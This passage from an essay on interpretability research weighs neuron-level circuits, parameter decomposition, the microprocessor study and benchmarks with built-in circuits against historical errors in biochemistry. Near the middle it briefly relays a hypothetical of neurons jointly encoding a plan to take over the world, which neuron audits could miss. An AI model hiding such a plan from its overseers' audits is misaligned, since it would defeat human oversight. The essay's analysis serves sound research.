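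A single neuron can therefore push the model in two opposite directions, by adding w or subtracting it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that a neuron pole is one of these two directions, positive or negative.

Olah argued that variables are more likely to line up with neurons where a layer operates on each neuron separately. Such an operation treats the neurons' own axes differently from any rotated ones. For example, suppose a simpler layer replaces negative values with zero, and two of its neurons compute 3 and −1. The layer passes on 3 and 0. If it applied the same rule to their sum and difference, 2 and 4, it would change neither, and converting back would give 3 and −1. The neurons' axes are lost once the block multiplies the activations by their output vectors and adds up the results.

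### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionary features went wrong by using the blocks' outputs, after the mixing, to represent neurons. Their own comparison uses the activations before the mixing.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and has to prefer "like" to "likes". There were four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit in each and 40 for testing it. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

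faithfulness = (preference with circuit − preference with all averaged) / (normal preference − preference with all averaged)

If the model prefers "like" by 4 points normally, by 0 when every neuron is averaged, and by 3.8 when only the neurons outside the circuit are averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 95%. A second test did the reverse, averaging the neurons in the circuit and leaving the rest alone, which should destroy the preference.

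Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of block outputs with the same performance. Dictionary features still did somewhat better, but the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The old method averaged the neuron's effect over several steps between two inputs, while the new one used a simplified copy of the model that is linear around a single input. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position where it matters) then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons.

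This is strong evidence against the belief that a behaviour involves too many neurons to list. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that dictionaries have, because neurons are parts of the model. But the test left the attention layers running, which carry information from the subject to the verb, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. Their connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80% of the model's preference.

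### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A second experiment looked for intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might identify Texas and then recall Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons that were important for this question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". An earlier Anthropic study had used dictionary-like features to find the same six groups in a different model.

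They then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Every group except "state" could change the model's first choice in the expected way. For most of a set of 50 such questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down switched the answer from the capital to the state.

In this model, the U.S. state seems to be an intermediate variable, and a few neurons carry much of the information about it. The group labels fit individual neurons less well than they fit the groups. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, since one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The diagram omits 234 of the 257 neurons because a person chose only the 23 that made sense.

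### Auditing neurons one pole at a time

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim that most neurons in modern models have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

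In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable. For one thing, they come from different models. A re-audit of GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, is a better comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from the model's 307,200.

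A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a change that large. The neurons are the same ones as in 2023, but the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood have changed. The two figures don't show how much each change contributed.

Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the Qwen result look a little cleaner than it is, because a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two successes. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those neurons would still have two different jobs.

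Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect cases close to the ones it already detects, and then cases close to those, as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on random-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

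Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated concepts in the same neurons only because they seldom appear at the same time. The best-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image network InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. If so, they proposed a variable without checking that the network used it.

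### Descriptions that make predictions

A description of a neuron should also predict cases that were not used to write it, because it is easy to find something that a set of examples has in common. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions.

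Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and put these predictions in its place, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

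They also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations are the easiest to describe. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on voyages in general and steam engines. If the model hardly uses weak activations, a researcher can reasonably leave them out. But a small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on rare inputs, just as a dictionary can omit many rare features and still reconstruct activations well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

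### One neuron for a Gospel and a hacking tool

Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it adds "John". The automatic description of its activity did not mention that name.

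Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three old objections to using neurons as the variables. The first is that neurons mix concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that each layer has its own code, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

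The 1% figure depends on using the J-lens to interpret what neurons add. The lens names only single-token concepts, so it could miss a second concept that has no token of its own. The figure also depends on what counts as one concept. The "John" neuron supplies one name, but that name is part of a program's name in one case and refers to a Gospel's author in the other.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This makes neurons useful even if they are not the best variables.

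### Cats, cars and pool tables

Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron the standard example of an unintelligible mixture, and now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes. The two descriptions predict different responses to some images.

| Image | "Cats and cars" | "V shape" | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Active | Active | Active |
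| Front of a car, seen at an angle | Active | Active | Active |
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Nose of a bullet train | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The pool table and the train clearly favour the new description, but it may still need work. The neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face either, and someone told only that it detects "pointed shapes" might have expected it to. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V. To find out which description suits the neuron's role in the network, researchers would have to see how later layers use it. Those layers might combine it with a detector for fur to recognize a cat, or with one for metal to recognize a car.

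Anyone with a copy of the network could always have shown it an image and read off this neuron's activation. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours and seen the same grid of images hundreds of times, but recognized the V only after asking what one thing the images might have in common, which then took about five seconds. The earlier mistake came from describing the images by the objects in them, which obscured what the outlines of a cat and a car have in common.

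More recording would have helped only if someone had chosen images that separate the two descriptions, and people tend to choose images that fit the description they already have. Neuroscientists know this problem well. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a brain cell that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because researchers pick the test images using their own visual intuitions. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead had a generative model alter the images according to how the cell responded. The same approach works on an artificial neuron, where the response is exact and the experiment can run indefinitely.

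### What counts as one meaning

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda objects, among other things, that the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures.

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why this is hard to settle. Someone interested in how the neuron developed will see one job with two offshoots. Predicting what it does now requires knowing about the letters "iy", the abbreviation and the full phrase, so someone with that aim may reasonably count two or three jobs from the same record. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on the threshold below which an activation is ignored, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. That position is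 fair, but it means the 90% figure gives the argument little support.

The right unit may also be smaller than a neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, so moderate and strong activations can stand for different things. Changing the activation only within one range altered the intended concept and damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron did.

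Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a label can be correct but incomplete. A researcher who knows most of what a neuron does will find it hard to guarantee that it does nothing else. What the label omits may not matter for everyday purposes, but it could be relevant to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Neurons may also matter in combination. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The small network with h₁ and h₂ has the same problem. Both of its middle neurons have a clear meaning, but a later layer could use h₁ − h₂ ("at least one input is on"), which neither neuron represents alone, so someone could label every neuron correctly and still miss this variable.

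Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all by hand. Most pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, and the weights help narrow down the ones that might. Cammarata expects the task to get easier as researchers understand more neurons, since each one they understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. This is plausible, but an audit of single neurons doesn't test it.

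### Dividing the weights instead

The researchers discussed so far all divide up activations, either neuron by neuron or along learned directions. Another group divides up the weights, as in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published in June 2025. Lee Sharkey, who works on the method at Goodfire, presents it as an answer to the limitations of sparse autoencoders in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

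Activations depend on the inputs as well as on the network. If two things always occur together in the data, they will also occur together in the activations, and a dictionary may give them a single feature even though the network handles them separately. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same whatever the input. A dictionary also lists the directions that appear in a layer without showing how the network computes or uses them.

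The method, stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each table of weights as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ

Each component reads one weighted sum of the incoming numbers (given by v) and writes the result along one direction (given by u). Small helper networks estimate how important each component is on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then scales every component by

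importance + (1 − importance) × random number between 0 and 1

A component with importance 1 keeps its full size, while one with importance 0 shrinks by a random amount. Training optimizes the components to add up to the original weights, leave the network's output unchanged under this random shrinking, and have as little total importance as possible.

For example, in the small network with h₁ and h₂, all four weights from the inputs to the middle layer are 1. A single component can add the two inputs and send the sum to both middle units. The weights could also be split into one component for each input, or one for each middle unit. All three versions add up to the same weights, but they need different numbers of components on some inputs.

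| x₁, x₂ | One component that adds the inputs | One component per input | One component per middle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The method would select the single component. The resulting explanation is that both middle units work from the same sum, which a list of neurons doesn't make obvious.

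The last input also shows why the shrinking is random. When both inputs are 1, deleting the single component leaves the output at 0, which happens to be correct. Halving it gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1, which is wrong. If we only tested deletion, we would conclude that the component didn't matter here.

The 2025 work tested the method mainly on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In one, five input features had to share two hidden units, and the method found a separate component for each feature. Those networks are much simpler than a language model, but they have a known right answer to check the method's results against, which real models lack.

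The result of dividing the weights also depends on the choice of inputs. The weights stay fixed, but researchers have to run the network on those inputs to find out which components are important. If x₁ and x₂ are never both 1 in the data, the last input disappears from the table and all three versions have a total of 2.

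## The argument that inference from complete records repeats the old errors

Neurons, learned directions and pieces of the weights are all proposals about where a network's steps lie. Biochemists also had to propose the steps of fermentation before they could test them, and they often proposed the wrong ones. The case for expecting similar mistakes about networks has four premises:

1. Biochemists made their errors partly because they could not observe the steps of fermentation and respiration.
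2. Researchers can observe every activation of a network.
3. The steps that an explanation needs are functions of the activations, and the record does not label them.
4. Choosing those functions requires assumptions that the record alone does not test.

Therefore, researchers can make errors of the old kind even with complete access.

The last two premises support the conclusion, while the first two explain why someone might have hoped to avoid the old errors. The conclusion is only that such errors are possible. To learn how often they happen, researchers need to test their methods on systems whose workings they already know.

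### Objections to the premises

Even with a film of every atom, viewers would still have had to decide what to look for. One could object that such a film would have corrected every one of the old errors, so researchers who have the equivalent for a network should be safe. But a network contains nothing as easy to follow as an atom. When a unit adds 6 and 8 and passes on 14, the two original numbers can't be recovered from the 14 alone.

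Premise 2 holds only for inputs that somebody runs. On some rare text, a language model could take a step that no existing record contains. This limitation supports the argument's conclusion, because it gives researchers one more way to go wrong. On the inputs they do run, researchers have better access to the model than any natural scientist has to what they study.

Recent audits of neurons give a reason to doubt premise 3. If most neurons have one job each, researchers don't need to construct functions of the activations, because each step already has its own activation. Williams and colleagues hold that neurons, weights and attention heads (the parts that move information between token positions) often fail to match functional roles. Kästner and Crook likewise expect many components to be spread over several units. The audits suggest that neurons match functional roles more often than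 researchers had thought. But even a neuron with a single job has no description attached, so researchers could misread the V-shape neuron for years.

Mathematicians have an answer to premise 4, at least for sparse dictionaries. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points to classical results that, like the theorem of Peng and colleagues, show that the activations alone determine the dictionary under certain conditions. But nobody knows how closely real networks meet those conditions, and dictionary learning adds its own assumptions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), it splits broad concepts into narrower ones even when the concepts form a hierarchy, so a split in the dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks the hierarchy.

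A more practical reply is that researchers don't have to rely on the record alone. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the input is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit that keeps only A and holds B at 0 gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit that keeps only B. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

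Setting A to 0 while the input is 1 leaves the full network's output at 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the full network output 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the full network in every such test.

Interventions can therefore test some of the assumptions that ordinary runs leave untested, but not all of them, since a description using the two products and one using their sum and difference predict the same output under every intervention on their layer. Researchers also make new assumptions when they design an intervention, for instance about what should replace a signal they remove.

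### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect. That team's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

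Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as three kinds of behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each one only started up.

None of the methods produced the explanation that a student of electrical engineering would give. In that explanation, the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a circuit that adds two numbers. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use. The processor then reads the next instruction.

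| Method | What it returned | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | Transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors closely tuned to brightness | The tuned transistors they examined were not directly related to the pixel's brightness |
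| Measure correlations between pairs | Very weak ones, as if transistors were independent | Patterns across 64 transistors were far from independent |
| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences between regions | It also found a false link and missed a real one |
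| Summarize all transistors with six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches were real but revealed little about how the chip computes |

They disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 affected only a single game, probably because the three programs used the same basic circuits in different ways while starting up, and not because those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong or Pitfall.

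The six components are the closest counterpart to a sparse dictionary, since both describe activity as a weighted sum of learned parts. Jonas and Kording compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew and found some good matches. In a brain or a network, researchers might take such a match as evidence that the system uses the signal. The chip did use these signals, yet someone who knew all the matches still couldn't have explained how it adds two numbers.

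### Was the test fair?

The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some at an early presentation said they had had the same idea years before, and others said it attacked a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought it expressed a doubt many thoughtful people shared. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, a brain does not respond the same way every time, and it has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. It also stores what it learns in its own connections, whereas a chip runs programs that come from outside.

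Neural networks fall between chips and brains. They give exactly repeatable results, as chips do, but store what they have learned in their weights, as brains do in their connections. This makes one of the study's failures less worrying for interpretability. The search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to fail because the game's program was never in the transistors. But a network's ability to match verbs to subjects is in its weights, and a search for the neurons involved found about 200.

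Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording left out the most useful experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests setting the voltages on a single transistor and observing what it does, then doing the same with small groups to identify logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, these experiments might produce the explanation an engineer wants. Benster adds that researchers would need to know which parts form a module, and that nobody knows whether the brain has modules of this kind.

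Jonas and Kording similarly concede that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) treats their study as a test of the broader question of whether examining hardware is the best way to discover the processes it carries out. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers, too, have underused evidence from a network's behaviour in their search for mechanisms.

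The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence that full recordings and crude damage are not enough. It provides much less evidence about the interventions that network researchers now routinely use to test specific hypotheses.

### Networks with a built-in algorithm

Interpretability researchers can run a closer test by building a network around a known algorithm. They write the algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The tool Tracr then converts the program into weights. These weights look unlike those of an ordinary network, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains new networks to keep the program's variables in the same places with more realistic weights. Its 86 networks pass every interchange test for the program's variables, and their outputs stay the same when researchers intervene on parts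 the program does not use. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead builds a known algorithm into a language model that has already had ordinary training.

Methods for locating circuits do well on networks with known, built-in circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used AUC to score how well such methods ranked the circuit's connections above the others. One method learned from the correct circuits in 25 cases and reached a median AUC of 0.946 on 16 new ones. Another learned by finding which connections preserve the network's output, without training on correct circuits, and scored 0.950. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind because there is no established way to find the true circuit of an ordinary network. Both methods only locate the circuit, so a researcher still has to work out what its parts compute.

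A good circuit is of little use if researchers can't recognize it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined scores like those Arora and colleagues used, which compare a circuit with the full network after replacing the signals outside the circuit with zeros, average values, or signals from another prompt. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench networks and in four tasks for ordinary language models. They counted one circuit as better if it reproduced the full network's answers more often on new prompts (or, for one task, gave more correct answers), whether or not it resembled the built-in circuit.

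With zeros as replacements, the score sometimes ranked worse circuits above better ones. In one InterpBench network, it did so in 72% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered version. In those cases, the worse circuits reproduced the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the better ones.

Signals from other prompts worked better. With them, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7–16.3% of comparisons, depending on the task, and the typical loss was about one percentage point or less. Some of these small reversals probably occur because the score compares the probabilities of all possible outputs, while the check uses only the answer.

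Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices partly to the replaced signals. A circuit still receives input from the rest of the network, and two circuits can react differently when that input is false. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices that had persisted on new prompts. That figure is generous, because they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

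An untrained network can reveal a different kind of mistake. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers to predict symbols from a known process instead of building in an algorithm. The process moves between four hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces one of six symbols. The study then sorted the transformers' activations into four groups and estimated how often one group followed another.

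| Error in the estimated probabilities (0 is perfect) | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols give clear clues to the state | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Symbols give weaker clues | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Symbols give very weak clues | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The untrained network gave nearly the same estimates as the first trained network. Someone who compared the trained network only with shuffled groups would have missed this and might have concluded that training had taught it the process. Training made a clear difference only with the weaker clues.

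The estimates alone couldn't separate what the network had learned from what it started with, but interventions showed that the groups affected its output. With clear clues, replacing an activation with the average for a chosen state moved the trained network's prediction much closer to the symbols that state produces. Using the average for a wrong state moved the prediction further away.

### The four errors in networks

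Buchner attributed a dozen steps to one enzyme because he could not see what happened between sugar and alcohol. The closest case in a neural network is an error node in a circuit graph, whose unexplained remainder can include a whole step. But an error node marks the layer and token position where something is missing, and Buchner had no comparable sign that he had missed any steps. Network researchers can also save every value between the first layer and the last, so they will treat many steps as one only if they choose a coarse description.

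Harden and Young set aside a real intermediate because it fermented slowly in juice that lacked an enzyme. A researcher who removes a concept from a network and sees no change may also dismiss a variable that the network uses. This could have happened with Ouro, but for a different reason, since its later passes rebuilt the removed concept.

The circuits that Geng and colleagues tested are a closer match. Cutting a circuit out of a network deprives it of signals it normally receives, just as pressing the juice out of yeast left an enzyme behind. The circuit is easier to repair, because Geng and colleagues had a copy of every missing signal and could put back any of them, whereas decades passed before Meyerhof added the missing enzyme.

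Neuberg and Kerb included in their pathway to alcohol a substance that did not belong there. Researchers studying networks have many chances to repeat this error, because a probe can read quantities that no later layer uses. Experiments can mislead in similar ways too. The enzyme that consumes methylglyoxal serves a route that normally matters little, and the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues described has a similar idle pathway, which an intervention can activate. But the network result is easier to check, because a researcher can hold the idle unit at its usual value and repeat the swap, whereas a biochemist could not switch off an enzyme without a suitable poison.

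The biochemists who searched for a high-energy compound were looking for the wrong kind of thing, because the intermediate was a proton gradient. Researchers who look for one direction per concept may be making the same mistake when a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. However, a complete record of a network contains everything needed to calculate a variable of any form, whereas no list of compounds included the gradient. Biochemists also destroyed the gradient when they broke mitochondria open, a problem that doesn't arise in recording a network. Researchers studying networks can still repeat the biochemists' habit of searching only for the kind of thing found in earlier cases.

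### What access changes

A network gives the same numbers every time it runs on the same input, so if two teams disagree about the same network, they can compare their code, data and settings until they find the cause. Batches of yeast juice, by contrast, could differ for reasons nobody knew, so a chemist who failed to reproduce a result couldn't tell whether the claim was wrong or the juice was different.

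Researchers can intervene on any part of a network, while biochemists depended on finding poisons that happened to block a single step. Network researchers can also study the whole working system. If they damage it during an experiment, they know exactly what they changed and can undo it.

Random baselines are another advantage of studying neural networks. Researchers can easily create an untrained network to learn which results appear even without training, but nobody could grow yeast with random enzymes to make the same comparison. Interpretability researchers can also use InterpBench to practise on networks with pathways designed in advance, which nobody could do with a cell.

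The same access also makes it easy to produce explanations that fit. A chemist who proposed an intermediate had to name a substance and then make it, find it or feed it to yeast. Geng and colleagues obtained 1,680 circuits from four automatic methods, each taking at most half an hour per circuit. The exhaustive search of a tiny exclusive-or network found tens of thousands of consistent interpretations. Suppose a false explanation has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck. A chemist who tests five candidates will probably not be fooled, but if a program tests 10,000, about 100 false ones will pass on average.

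People can do the same thing on a small scale without noticing. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. Testing on new data eliminates most explanations that passed by luck, but not those that fit for a systematic reason, such as the false explanation of the two-neuron network that works whenever c stays the same.

### Three conclusions a reader might draw

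One could reasonably conclude that access to the network removes the problem. Biochemists corrected all four errors with far worse tools, and their decisive experiments have quick, exact counterparts in networks. Researchers can restore a missing part, block one step, or measure both sides of a boundary. The fourth premise concerns only the record, and researchers can run these experiments as well.

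Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient for the task. When a transformer could handle inputs longer than those in its training, the result was often a simple, readable program that nobody had built in. On this view, large language models are harder to interpret mainly because they are large.

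A more pessimistic reader could conclude that complete access does not solve the problem. Of the four historical errors, only Buchner's was mainly a failure to observe. The others came from trusting a bad test, explaining away a failed one, and looking for the wrong kind of thing, and a network researcher can make all three mistakes with perfect data. Jonas and Kording had perfect data, yet many of their methods' results were exact, repeatable and misleading. Geng and colleagues found that a standard score can rank a built-in circuit below one that performs much worse. Precise numbers may even make such mistakes harder to notice, because a wrong explanation can score very well.

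The remaining possibility is that researchers with full access to a network no longer lack data, but lack criteria for choosing between interpretations of it. Biochemists' disagreements usually ended when someone made the right measurement. After Negelein and Brömel isolated diphosphoglyceric acid, for example, nobody had to argue about whether it existed. But no measurement would settle some disagreements about networks. Cammarata and Nanda could agree on every activation of a neuron and still disagree about whether it has one function or three.

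*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) offers some support for this view from tests on language models. When researchers specified the variable to look for, a search guided by that choice located it better than any other method tested. Dictionary features, which nobody specifies in advance, matched such variables no better than single neurons did. This may mean that locating a variable is easier than deciding which variables to look for, or it could just mean that current dictionaries are poor.

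Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field's attention is moving from what researchers can see inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. They find that neuroscientists face the same difficulties and propose five principles for reasoning from observations to mechanisms.
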